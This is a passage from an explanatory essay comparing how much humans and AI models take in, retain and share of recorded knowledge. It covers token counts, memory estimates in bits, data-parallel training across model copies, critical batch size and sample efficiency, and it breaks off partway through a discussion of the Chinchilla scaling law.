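Much of this inherited knowledge reaches people through language, and some of it is in the words themselves. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) describe a vocabulary as thousands of abstractions that earlier speakers found. Few people, if any, could invent a system of number words, but children pick one up while learning to talk. A child who can count can tell 35 cherries from 36. Adults who lack number words struggle with exact quantities even when everyone around them counts.

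Larger populations seem to develop larger vocabularies. Muthukrishna and Henrich report that the average American knows roughly ten times as many words as someone in a small-scale society. They also cite a study of Polynesian languages, which found that growing populations were more likely to gain words and less likely to lose them. A larger vocabulary gives a learner more distinctions that other people have already worked out, though it doesn't make its speakers cleverer in general, and many of the extra words would be useless to a forager.

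Lupyan and colleagues argue that any sufficiently powerful learner, human or artificial, can absorb these abstractions. A network has to learn a good deal about what words describe in order to predict the next word across stories, recipes and scientific papers. Yaman and colleagues found a small sign of this when their simulated learners worked out which items were alike from how they combined in the game. The learners' answers correlated at 0.65 with those of a language model trained on ordinary text, which apparently contained much of the same practical knowledge about stones and branches.

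The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues take an opposing view of language in humans. Hearing or reading sentences activates a particular brain network, while arithmetic and working out what others are thinking don't activate it. They conclude that language is for communication and that thought doesn't depend on it.

Lupyan and colleagues reply that a skill can shape how the rest of the brain develops and then become separate by adulthood. Deaf children who grow up without a sign language have trouble with spatial reasoning and with understanding what others believe. Adults who lose language after a stroke do worse on some reasoning tests but can still understand what others believe. Perhaps people need language to acquire that ability but not to keep it. These cases are not controlled experiments, though, and deaf children without a sign language also miss much of the ordinary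 contact through which other children learn.

Claim 2 can hold even if Fedorenko is right that language only carries messages between minds, because language can still pass the number system to a new learner. It is less certain how much an artificial learner can gain from language alone. Lupyan and colleagues acknowledge that the direct test would be to compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They predict that networks trained without language would struggle with abilities such as analogy, but their argument is based mostly on what language models have already learned to do. They also note that these models see far more language than any person does.

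### Dividing the credit

Part of the brain's contribution is an unusual ability to learn from others. Henrich cites a 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees, with both getting about two-thirds right. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about three-quarters right and the apes about a third. Human experimenters ran the tests and the children had already lived among people for over two years, both of which may have widened the gap.

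An experiment can measure the effect of changing either culture or the brain while the other stays the same. Such results can't show that culture accounts for, say, 90% of a person's ability, because the two combine the way length and width determine the area of a field, and it makes no sense to ask what share of the area comes from the length.

If a child and a chimpanzee grow up in the same house, only the child learns to hold a conversation, and nearly all of that difference comes from the brain. A modern engineer can build things that a hunter-gatherer of 20,000 years ago could not, but the two had much the same kind of brain, so culture must explain nearly all of the difference. The lifetime estimate is the same for the engineer and the hunter-gatherer.

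## How much of recorded human knowledge do a person and a model each take in?

Claim 2 is that a model trained on humanity's records takes in more of what other people have learned than any person does. How much more depends on what you count. A model reads far more text than a person, but it can store only a small part of that text and sometimes makes up what it doesn't know.

### Words in

Children hear or read between 2 and 7 million words a year, which adds up to 24 to 84 million by age 12. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters, rounded this up to 100 million words to set their limit, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025).

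Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He assumes 2,000 words an hour. Over sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years, that comes to 210 million words, or nearly 12 million a year, which is well above the BabyLM range.

A keen reader who reads for two hours a day for sixty years, at 250 words a minute, takes in about 660 million words. Everyday language at Patel's rate over eighty years adds another 930 million, for a total of 1.6 billion words, or about 2 billion tokens. Cannell's estimate of 3 billion words by age thirty is much higher and would require 285 words in every waking minute, which is believable only because he includes inner monologue. Even someone who read for sixteen hours a day from birth to eighty would read less than 9 billion tokens.

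Few developers of the largest models publish comparable figures, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, does. Its V4-Pro model, released in 2026, was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Patel estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated for Epoch AI that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public text good enough to train on, with a 90% chance that the true number lies between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. They count a token as 0.8 English words, and the table uses the same conversion.

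| Reader | Tokens | How many times more V4-Pro trained on | Size relative to the stock of public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child by age 12 (BabyLM) | 125 million | 260,000 | 1 part in 2.4 million |
| Person by adulthood (Patel) | 200 million | 165,000 | 1 part in 1.5 million |
| Keen reader over a lifetime | 2 billion | 16,500 | 1 part in 150,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 1 | 1 part in 9 |

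Patel puts the gap between people and models at close to a million-fold, which is right only for the top of his range. For V4-Pro, the gap is about a sixth as large.

The share of all public text that V4-Pro was trained on may not be a ninth. DeepSeek is vague about what the 33 trillion training tokens were, and some may be repeats. Villalobos and colleagues also multiplied their estimate of the stock by two to five, reaching 300 trillion tokens, because developers can train on the same text several times without much loss. Without that adjustment, there would be 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text, and 33 trillion would be between a fifth and a half of it.

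Counting tokens also exaggerates how much more knowledge a model takes in than a person does. Thousands of web pages explain logarithms, and the hundredth explanation adds little to the first. The stock of public text also excludes private messages, images, video, and whatever people know but never wrote down.

People also learn through their senses, and estimates of that intake depend almost entirely on how it is converted to tokens. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, a post on an internet forum, counts every signal from 130 million light-sensitive cells in the eye and reaches 31,728 trillion tokens by age thirty. Readers objected that the optic nerves carry only about 1 to 10 million bits a second to the brain. The author recalculated using the top of that range, subtracted time asleep, and got 157 trillion tokens, still nearly five times V4-Pro's training data.

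Patel guesses that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, counting what comes in through the senses. Villalobos and colleagues treat a second of video as about 30 tokens of text. At that rate, eighteen years of waking sight come to 11 billion tokens. This is at the bottom of Patel's range and about one three-thousandth of V4-Pro's data.

No conversion rate is obviously correct, but the choice matters less than it seems to, because most of what comes in through the eyes is repetition and only a tiny part is other people's discoveries. Words are a better measure of how much recorded knowledge each takes in. Measured in words, V4-Pro took in about 16,500 times as much as the keen reader, and more than 3,000 times as much as someone who did nothing but read for eighty years.

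### What stays

Neither people nor models retain everything they read. Researchers measure the retained information in bits. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. If a university could have opened in any of about 500 years, identifying the right year takes nine bits, because nine yes-or-no questions can distinguish among 512 options.

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an ordinary adult remembers around 10^9 bits in total. He drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and then took a test minutes or days later. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains that the tests often offered a choice of answers, so that even a vague memory would show up. Many experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, and subtracting their scores from the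 other group's removed the effect of good guessing.

Landauer divided the amount people remembered by the time they had spent studying and got about two bits per second, whatever the material. At that rate, seventy years of sixteen-hour days would produce 3 × 10^9 bits. He also accounted for losses from long-term memory, and his several methods gave results of about the same size. Merkle considers the figure accurate only to within a factor of ten.

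A billion bits is a surprisingly small estimate for human memory. It equals 125 megabytes, which would fit many times over on a cheap memory card. Estimates based on the brain's hardware are far higher. They usually assume a few bits for each of 10^13 to 10^15 synapses. Merkle distrusts this method because the brain is highly redundant, and a synapse may exist without adding to memory.

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues tried to measure how precisely a single synapse can store information. In tissue from a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, they found places where one cell connected twice to the same branch of another. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference in their sizes shows how imprecisely a synapse's size reflects the signals it has received.

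*Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (Hunter, 1988) responded to Landauer, who replied the same year with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. As its title indicates, Landauer had measured what people retain, which may be much less than a brain could hold. In his original paper, he speculated that people recall facts so flexibly because they have far more hardware than the facts require.

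Researchers can control everything a model is trained on. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on sets of facts with a simple structure, such as "USA, capital, Washington D.C." Because they knew how many bits each set contained, they could work out how many the model had stored. The models could store at most 2 bits per parameter, even when the researchers cut the precision of each parameter to 8 bits. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

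Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences of tokens instead. A random sequence has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising some of it. They trained small models on larger and larger random datasets until the total amount memorised levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra precision went unused.

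Models trained on ordinary text also memorised particular passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace those memories with general patterns that apply to many passages. A general pattern takes up less room than the examples it covers, just as a rule for forming plurals is shorter than a list of every plural. This is partly why a model can be useful after reading far more than it can store.

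The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the task, though. In a similar experiment, small models trained to memorise random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026)).

Take a model with a trillion parameters, such as the one that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI describes in *Kimi K2* (2025). Its capacity, compared with Landauer's 10^9 bits for a person, would be:

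- at 0.8 bits per parameter, 8 × 10^11 bits, or 800 times as much
- at 2 bits per parameter, 2 × 10^12 bits, or 2,000 times as much
- at 3.6 bits per parameter, 3.6 × 10^12 bits, or 3,600 times as much

This is a long extrapolation. The largest model in the capacity measurements by Morris and colleagues had about 7 million parameters, and Kimi K2 is almost 150,000 times bigger. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, but there is evidence for counting them all. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested how many obscure facts models know and found that, for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicts the score better than the number used per token.

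Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, roughly 78,000 times as many as Patel's young adult. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store about one bit for every eight of those tokens. Its total capacity would then be about 2,000 times Landauer's figure for a person, a much smaller gap than the one in tokens. Kimi (2026) reports 2.8 trillion parameters for the newer Kimi K3, which could store 5,600 times Landauer's figure at the same rate.

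But these ratios compare Landauer's estimate of what people had actually kept with upper limits on what models could hold. Using upper limits for both reverses the result, because a brain with 10^14 synapses at 2 bits each could hold 2 × 10^14 bits, a hundred times as much as Kimi K2. Nobody knows how much of that capacity a brain can use, though there is also some uncertainty, to a lesser degree, about how much the model can use of its trillion parameters.

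A person and a model also store different kinds of information. Landauer's estimate leaves out physical skills such as riding a bicycle, and a good part of what it includes must be private, like the layout of one's house or a cousin's face. A model's parameters have to hold grammar and methods of reasoning as well as facts. A 2,000-fold difference in storage therefore doesn't mean that the model knows 2,000 times as many facts about chemistry.

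### Answers out

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made the best-known claim about how much models know. In May 2023, he said that models know a thousand times as much as a human, although they have far fewer connections than a brain (Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). Brown reports no calculation behind the number. It falls within the range of the storage estimates for a trillion-parameter model, but those estimates don't measure how well a model can answer questions.

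Results on broad tests support part of what he said. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, covers 57 subjects, including law, medicine, physics and history. GPT-4, the leading model when Hinton spoke, scored 86%. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced the test, estimates that experts answering in their own subjects would score about 90%. Paid non-specialists scored 35%, and guessing would give 25%. No individual is an expert in all 57 subjects, so GPT-4 already had broader knowledge than anyone alive.

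That result doesn't show that a model knows a thousand times as much as a person. If an expert knew one of the 57 subjects perfectly and nothing about the rest, a model that knew them all would know 57 times as much. Dividing medicine into its hundreds of specialities would raise that number, and combining physics with chemistry would lower it. Hinton didn't choose a unit of knowledge, so "a thousand times as much" has no definite meaning.

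MMLU is also a weak measure of how many facts a model stores. Bojie Li notes that a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters scores as well as a 2023 model with 70 billion. Developers have found ways to fit reasoning and language skills into fewer parameters. But a model has to store facts such as the year a small museum opened, because it can't work them out from anything else.

To test for facts of this kind, Li collected 1,400 short questions in seven levels of obscurity. Some ask for the founding year of a bridge, a journal or a sports club. Others ask what a particular computer scientist works on, and an answer counts only if it also includes a checkable detail, such as a real paper or co-author. Otherwise, a model could often get credit by guessing a plausible field.

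Across 93 models of known size, the scores rose by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in parameters. Li found that newer models scored no better than older ones of the same size. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer the questions about researchers whose work had been cited only 10 to 50 times.

The link between size and score is probably somewhat weaker than it looks. Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, arguing that such questions tend to be ambiguous. Some surely were, but the rule also removes evidence that size doesn't always help. Li, who works at the AI company Pine AI, tested the questions to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. These estimates can be off by up to about a factor of three in either direction. The failure on obscure people is easier to trust because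 it doesn't depend on the size estimates.

Models are weak on rare facts partly because they need to see a fact many times to memorise it. Bojie Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take a model of about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A model sees a fact that appears on one web page far fewer times than that in training. Models that can look things up do better on less popular facts than models that rely on memory, but a person with a search engine can look them up too.

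A model may generate a false answer when it fails to recall the correct one. For three years, Li and a few colleagues asked new models about Hackergame, a computer security contest that students at a Chinese university run every year. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could confirm that the contest existed but gave false names for its challenges. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from 2023. By April 2026, several models could name challenges from more than one year.

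Li's main test doesn't show how common such inventions are, because it scores a made-up answer the same as "I don't know." Closely related models also tend to invent the same wrong answers, often enough that Li uses the overlap as a sign of shared ancestry. Comparing answers from related models is therefore a poor way to check a rare fact.

Hinton is right about breadth, and for facts that many people have written about, a thousand is a believable figure. But a person can still know far more than a model about the few subjects they know best. A researcher with thirty citations has colleagues who can describe her work without looking it up. The students who ran Hackergame could presumably have named its challenges from memory in 2024, when GPT-4o answered with made-up ones.

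## Why can copies of a model pool what they learn when people cannot?

A single chip would have needed 28,000 years to train Grok 4. Developers do that much training in months by running many copies of a model at once, giving each copy different text, and combining what they learn. If a thousand people each read a different book, each person still knows only one book. Geoffrey Hinton considers this difference one reason models know so much more than any one person.

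### Mortal and immortal knowledge

Manufacturers make digital chips so precisely that two of them running the same program get the same result. Hinton (2023) points out in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that this precision takes a lot of energy but separates what a model has learned from the machine that learned it. The model's parameters are a file, so if the machine burns down, anyone who has the file can load it onto another machine. Hinton therefore calls such a model immortal.

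No two brains have the same neurons with the same connections, and learning adjusts each synapse to suit the particular cells it joins. Even if a scanner could record every synapse in a physicist's brain, a student couldn't use the recording, because the student's brain has no matching set of neurons to copy it to. Hinton calls this "mortal computation" because the connections are lost when the physicist dies.

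What a model has learned can also be lost when its hardware fails, as a person's knowledge is lost when they die. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview for Sana's podcast, Hinton describes spending his last couple of years at Google on analog hardware, which computes with physical quantities instead of exact digits. He hoped to run large language models on about 30 watts, as a brain does, instead of something like a megawatt, but he never got it to work. Each piece of analog hardware would be slightly different and the model would learn to rely on those differences, so its parameters wouldn't work on another machine.

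When a physicist dies, some of what she knew survives in her students and textbooks, but every new reader still has to study the textbooks to learn it.

### How copies combine what they learn

The usual way to train copies together is data parallelism, which McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, describe as splitting a batch of data among several devices and combining the results. It works like this:

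1. Every copy starts with the same parameters.
2. Each copy makes predictions about a different part of the batch.
3. Each copy computes an update, a list of how much to raise or lower every parameter to improve those predictions.
4. The copies exchange their updates, take the average and apply it to their parameters.

All the copies are then identical again, and the next round begins.

A simple example is a model with two parameters, its estimates of the price of an apple and the price of a pear. Both estimates start at 2, but the real prices are 6 for an apple and 10 for a pear. Copy 1 reads a receipt for an apple, and copy 2 reads a receipt for a pear. Each update corrects half of the error.

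| | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters in both copies | 2 | 2 |
| Update from copy 1 | +2 | 0 |
| Update from copy 2 | 0 | +4 |
| Average update | +1 | +2 |
| New parameters in both copies | 3 | 4 |

Copy 1 now has a better estimate for pears, though it has never read a receipt for pears. Each round removes a quarter of the remaining error, so after ten rounds both copies estimate 5.77 for an apple and 9.55 for a pear.

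A single model that read both receipts and averaged the two updates would get exactly the same numbers, so the copies are more like one student who can read many pages at once than a class of students.

### Why teaching is slower

People have to put what they know into words. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) found in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* that speech conveys about 39 bits per second. Ten native speakers of each of 17 languages read 15 short texts aloud for the study, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*. Spanish speakers, for example, say more syllables per second than Vietnamese speakers, but each Spanish syllable carries less information.

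Ordinary conversation probably conveys less than 39 bits per second. That figure accounts for how well one syllable predicts the next, but listeners use much more context. The word "protein" is rare, but easy to guess when someone is explaining why people should eat more fish. In *From "um" to "yeah"*, Bergey and DeDeo (2024) used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was from the previous 128 tokens of an English conversation. By this measure, conversation conveyed about 13 bits per second.

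In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits when they average their updates. At 39 bits per second, a person would have to talk for about 800 years without a break to convey as much.

This comparison exaggerates the difference. An update can't contain more information about the world than the text it came from, so most of the trillion bits are not new knowledge. Comparing how much each learner retains is fairer. If a trillion-parameter model filled its capacity of about 2 × 10^12 bits in 100 days of training, it would retain about 230,000 bits per second, roughly 100,000 times Landauer's two bits per second for a person. According to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton said in a 2025 lecture that models are millions of times more efficient than people at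 sharing information. That is plausible for the bits that copies exchange but probably too high for what they learn from those bits.

A faster way of talking might not help people much. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate by Zheng and Meister that all of a person's behaviour amounts to about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about 10^9 bits per second. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that this limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Even if they are right, a violinist cannot send a pupil the signals that control her own fingers.

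Hinton compares human teaching to distillation, a method of training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the Sana interview, he says that when one person talks to another, the listener works out how to change their own connections so that they would have said the same thing. A student model doesn't need the same parameters as its teacher, or even the same number of them. Developers often use distillation to make a small model that behaves like a large one.

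A teacher model can give its student more information than a human teacher can. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the". A person completes the sentence with one word, such as "cup". A model produces a probability for every next token, perhaps 60% for "cup", 25% for "mug" and almost nothing for "shoe". From this one sentence, the student can learn that cups and mugs have similar uses.

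### When more copies stop helping

Averaging helps because each copy's update is a rough estimate of what would improve predictions on the whole dataset. A copy that happens to read three recipes will compute changes that suit recipes. Averaging over more text cancels out some of these accidents, just as a larger sample makes an opinion poll more accurate. Once the average is accurate, averaging over even more text helps little.

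McCandlish and colleagues derived a formula for how much one step of training improves the model:

improvement = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale measures how much the updates from different examples disagree. When the batch size equals the noise scale, a step achieves half the largest possible improvement. A batch ten times as large achieves 91% of it, and a batch a hundred times as large achieves 99%. The second tenfold increase in data and computation makes each step only about 9% more effective.

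The formula shows why the gains shrink, but researchers have had trouble using it to predict when they shrink in language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured this point directly in two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They continued training from versions saved at different stages, using several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did about as well as smaller ones. Early in training, even small batches were too large. The largest workable batch then grew quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. Estimates based on the noise scale were several orders of magnitude too low.

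If each copy read one such document per step, about 4,000 copies could work together without much waste. This is consistent with Hinton's description of thousands of copies learning at once. Larger training runs can probably use more. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) found that the useful batch size grows with the amount of training data and hardly at all with the size of the model. Its fitted formulas imply that a model ten times larger can use a batch about three times larger if its training data also grows tenfold, but only about 20% larger if the data stays the same.

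The limit matters because each training step starts from the parameters that the last one produced, so the steps have to happen one after another. With batches of 17 million tokens, training DeepSeek V4-Pro on its 33 trillion tokens would take about two million steps. A developer with a million times as many chips still couldn't run them all at once.

### Copies that drift apart

Copies also need fast connections to exchange updates. At 16 bits per parameter, one update for a trillion-parameter model is two terabytes, which would take nearly two days to send over a home internet connection of 100 megabits per second. Developers therefore usually keep the copies in one data center.

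Developers can reduce the amount of data that copies exchange by letting each copy train alone for hundreds of steps before averaging their parameters. Copies that are averaged every 500 steps instead of every step exchange a five-hundredth as much data. Developers have trained language models this way on computers in several countries. The method works only if the copies start with the same parameters and are averaged before they become too different.

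Averaging models' parameters can fail badly when the models have learned separately from the start. Suppose two models learn fruit prices, and each has two internal slots for storing them. One model sends apples to slot A, which holds a price of 6, and pears to slot B, which holds 10. The other happens to use the slots the opposite way round. Both always give the right price. But if you average their parameters, both slots contain 8 and each fruit goes half to one slot and half to the other, so the combined model gives a price of 8 for both apples and pears.

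Real models have many internal parts, which training can arrange in different ways. Simply averaging the parameters of an OpenAI model and a Google model therefore wouldn't pool what they have learned, even if both had the same number of parameters. One model would have to learn from the other's outputs, as people learn from what others say and write.

### Learning after release

"Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton said in 2023, according to Brown. This is true of copies that exchange updates during training, but mostly untrue of the copies that answer people's questions. If you teach a chatbot a card game, it can use the rules for the rest of the conversation because they are in the text it is working from. Its parameters usually stay the same, so another user's copy doesn't learn the game. Some chatbots save notes for later, but the model has to reread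 them as text each time.

In the Sana interview, Hinton says that connections in the brain change over many timescales. Hearing the word "cucumber" can make it easier to recognise the same word through noise five minutes later. He thinks this must come from temporary changes to synapses, because the brain doesn't have enough neurons to keep repeating every recent word. Most language models have no equivalent. They process many pieces of text at once with one set of parameters, and giving each piece its own temporary changes would make this less efficient.

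Developers could instead collect conversations and use them for further training, but new learning can overwrite old learning. Suppose the fruit model has reached the correct prices of 6 and 10. A shop then offers one apple and one pear together for 12, without changing their separate prices. The model predicts 16, so training on this receipt alone lowers both parameters by 2. The model now predicts the price of the pair correctly, but it predicts 4 for a single apple, which still costs 6.

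A model with billions of parameters has more room to store both facts, but the same problem can arise when old and new knowledge depend on the same parameters. To reduce this forgetting, developers can mix old examples into the new data, which takes extra computation, or change only a small part of the model for each new fact. The study of how models can keep learning without losing what they know is called continual learning.

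Even a model that never forgot anything would need protection from bad lessons. A person who believes a false rumour may mislead a few friends, but if developers trained a model on every conversation as soon as it ended, one user's lie could affect the copies that everyone else uses.

### What people gain from being different

In Henrich's equation for cultural change, a skill improves when the variation in learners' results outweighs the typical shortfall in copying. Perfect digital copies have neither variation nor shortfall, so both terms are zero and copying alone never improves the skill, however many copies there are. Any improvement has to come from further training or from something the copies do differently.

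People also approach problems differently. Hinton says in the Sana interview that some of his good students were technically very strong but not creative, while others were creative but not as strong technically, and that a lab needs a variety of students. Copies of one model can work on different parts of a problem, but they start with the same tendencies and blind spots.

Differences between reviewers are especially useful for checking work. If three reviewers each miss one error in five and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one error in 125. If they are identical and always respond the same way, all three will miss one in five. Human reviewers fall somewhere in between, because people who learned from the same textbook can share its mistakes. Copies of a chatbot can also give different answers, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Asking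 several copies may therefore catch a one-off mistake, but it is much less likely to catch a false belief they all learned in training.

One of Hinton's old experiments shows how much it matters whether errors are independent. He trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after giving half of the training examples the wrong label. Its error rate still fell to 5% or less. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine digits, each would appear only about 6% of the time, so the right label, at 50%, would still stand out. If half of all the 4s had been labelled 9 instead, neither label would have stood out for those images.

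Developers can create some of this variety by training several different models and distilling them into one. Hinton and his colleagues suggested this in one of the earliest papers on distillation, according to *Deep Neural Network Approximation for Custom Hardware* (2019). But training ten different models takes ten times as much computation as training one of the same size, while copying a finished model takes almost none.

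## Does a model's need for far more data cancel its advantage?

DeepSeek V4-Pro trained on about 165,000 times as many tokens as a person takes in by adulthood. It took in far more of what other people have learned, but it may also have needed far more text to learn any particular thing. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than AI models, and developers have made up for this weakness with more and better data. Others reply that most of the gap comes from comparing experienced people with networks that start from nothing. They also point to the models' small size and lack of planning methods.

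Even if models learn less from each example, this may not be much of a disadvantage, because a developer trains a model once and people can then use it billions of times.

### How large the gap is

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that someone who grows up with little conversation and no reading hears around 30 million words by age 20, while a keen reader from a talkative home might reach 400 million. Even a child at the low end of this range can learn a new board game at school. V4-Pro trained on about 880,000 times as many tokens as a person at the low end encounters, and 66,000 times as many as a person at the high end.

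The gap also appears in robotics and driving. Patel notes that people can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, while AI models still can't do complex, open-ended work with one after millions of hours of demonstrations. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's sixteen years of earlier experience, Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

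The driving figure is hard to check. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised driving system. At 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the teenager's waking life. But Tesla surely doesn't train on every mile of empty motorway, and nobody outside the company knows how few miles would have been enough.

Patel's strongest evidence concerns models that have already finished pretraining. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times. Judging by how much expert work developers buy, Patel also thinks a model needs something like a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, far more help than an educated person needs. But this is evidence of how much data developers use, which may be more than the minimum, since a sensible company buys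 extra data when that is cheaper than finding a way to do without it.

### What people start with

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues tested how much of a person's speed at a game comes from what they already know. Players normally assume that ladders are for climbing, keys open doors and spikes are dangerous. The researchers replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks, disguised which surfaces a player could stand on, and made similar things look different. When they hid the main visual cues together, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2. Players explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising moves.

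Removing most of these cues made little difference to a program that learned a smaller, related game from scratch, because it started with no information about what a ladder was for. But it learned more slowly when similar things no longer looked alike.

So prior knowledge made people more than ten times faster, but the gaps Patel describes are much larger. The true effect of prior knowledge is probably larger than measured, because no experiment can remove everything a player knows. Dubey's players still had normal eyesight and control of their hands, and expected objects to persist and causes to have effects.

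Some of this knowledge comes from childhood and some may come from evolution. Frank mentions the theory that infants are born with a basic understanding of objects, agents and events. If evolution is a kind of pretraining, a newborn has already had hundreds of millions of years of it, which the lifetime estimate leaves out.

The genome limits how much detail evolution can pass on. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four kinds, so it carries two bits, and the total is 750 megabytes. Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes corresponds to a full byte per letter. A trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, about 2,700 times as much as the genome's 750 megabytes. The genome has only 0.00006 bits for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses, so evolution cannot have set the strength of each synapse individually, as training sets each parameter.

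Patel concludes that evolution found good settings and goals for the learning process, but that the learning itself happens within a lifetime. The goals may matter a lot. A curious child looks for things it doesn't yet understand, and programs rewarded for novelty have learned Atari games whose ordinary rewards are too rare to guide them.

A small genome could also supply a useful starting point without containing many facts. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), Lee and colleagues first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of patterns that simple random rules produced on a grid. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without this preparation. It also did better than a model first trained on ten times as many tokens of web text. The patterns contained no knowledge about the world, but to predict them the model had to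 work out a hidden rule and apply it. A very short program can generate such patterns, so 750 megabytes of DNA might shape learning a good deal, although learning 1.6 times as fast would explain very little of a 165,000-fold gap.

Evolution also can't easily explain why trained models need so many examples of each new skill. If pretraining makes up for the evolution they missed, they should learn more like people afterwards.

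### Senses and conversation

Children see and touch what they hear about, which could make each word more informative. By some estimates, their sensory input is at least as large as a model's training data. But blind and deaf people reach the same general intelligence as everyone else, as Patel points out. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. Her case suggests that most of the billions of bits that come through the eyes are unnecessary, though it doesn't show that a mind could develop from text alone, because she could still feel objects and move among them.

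Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. He gives no measurement, and a deaf child in a signing family may see a lot of conversation. The difficulties of deaf children who grow up without a sign language suggest that deaf children do need language itself. This fits the view that people learn quickly partly because others give them ready-made abstractions.

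Frank also suggests that children benefit from the kind of language they hear. Adults simplify their speech for them, and children can answer back. The simplification alone doesn't seem to help models much. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) describes research in English, French and German which found that training on speech directed at children did not consistently improve what models learned about grammar. Because a model reading a transcript can't ask questions, this research doesn't show whether taking part in a conversation helps.

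### Learning from the prompt

The fairest comparison may be between an educated adult and a model that has finished training, because both can build on what they have already learned. A leading model can often use a newly invented notation correctly after seeing one example. It can also write code with an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the instructions once. Scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that give only a few examples of an unfamiliar rule, have risen steeply in the past two years.

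In 2023, Frank observed that models' ability to learn quickly seemed to appear only after training on very large amounts of data. A model may therefore need trillions of tokens to develop it. People need far fewer, but they don't start from nothing when they learn a board game either.

What a model learns from a prompt usually doesn't change its parameters. Learning that does change them takes many examples, so the gap between models and people in how much data they need is much smaller for using new information than for keeping it.

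### How much data a larger model would save

Larger models learn more from each token, and even the largest models have far fewer parameters than a brain has synapses. Patel takes a brain to have 100 trillion synapses and a leading model to have about 5 trillion parameters. If size explained the gap, developers could close it by building larger models. Patel argues that they can't, using a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 alongside a model called Chinchilla:

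L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. A/N^a is the loss added by having too small a model, and B/D^b is the loss added by having too little data.

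Suppose a developer has chosen N and D to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation. The saving from an infinitely large model then follows in four steps.

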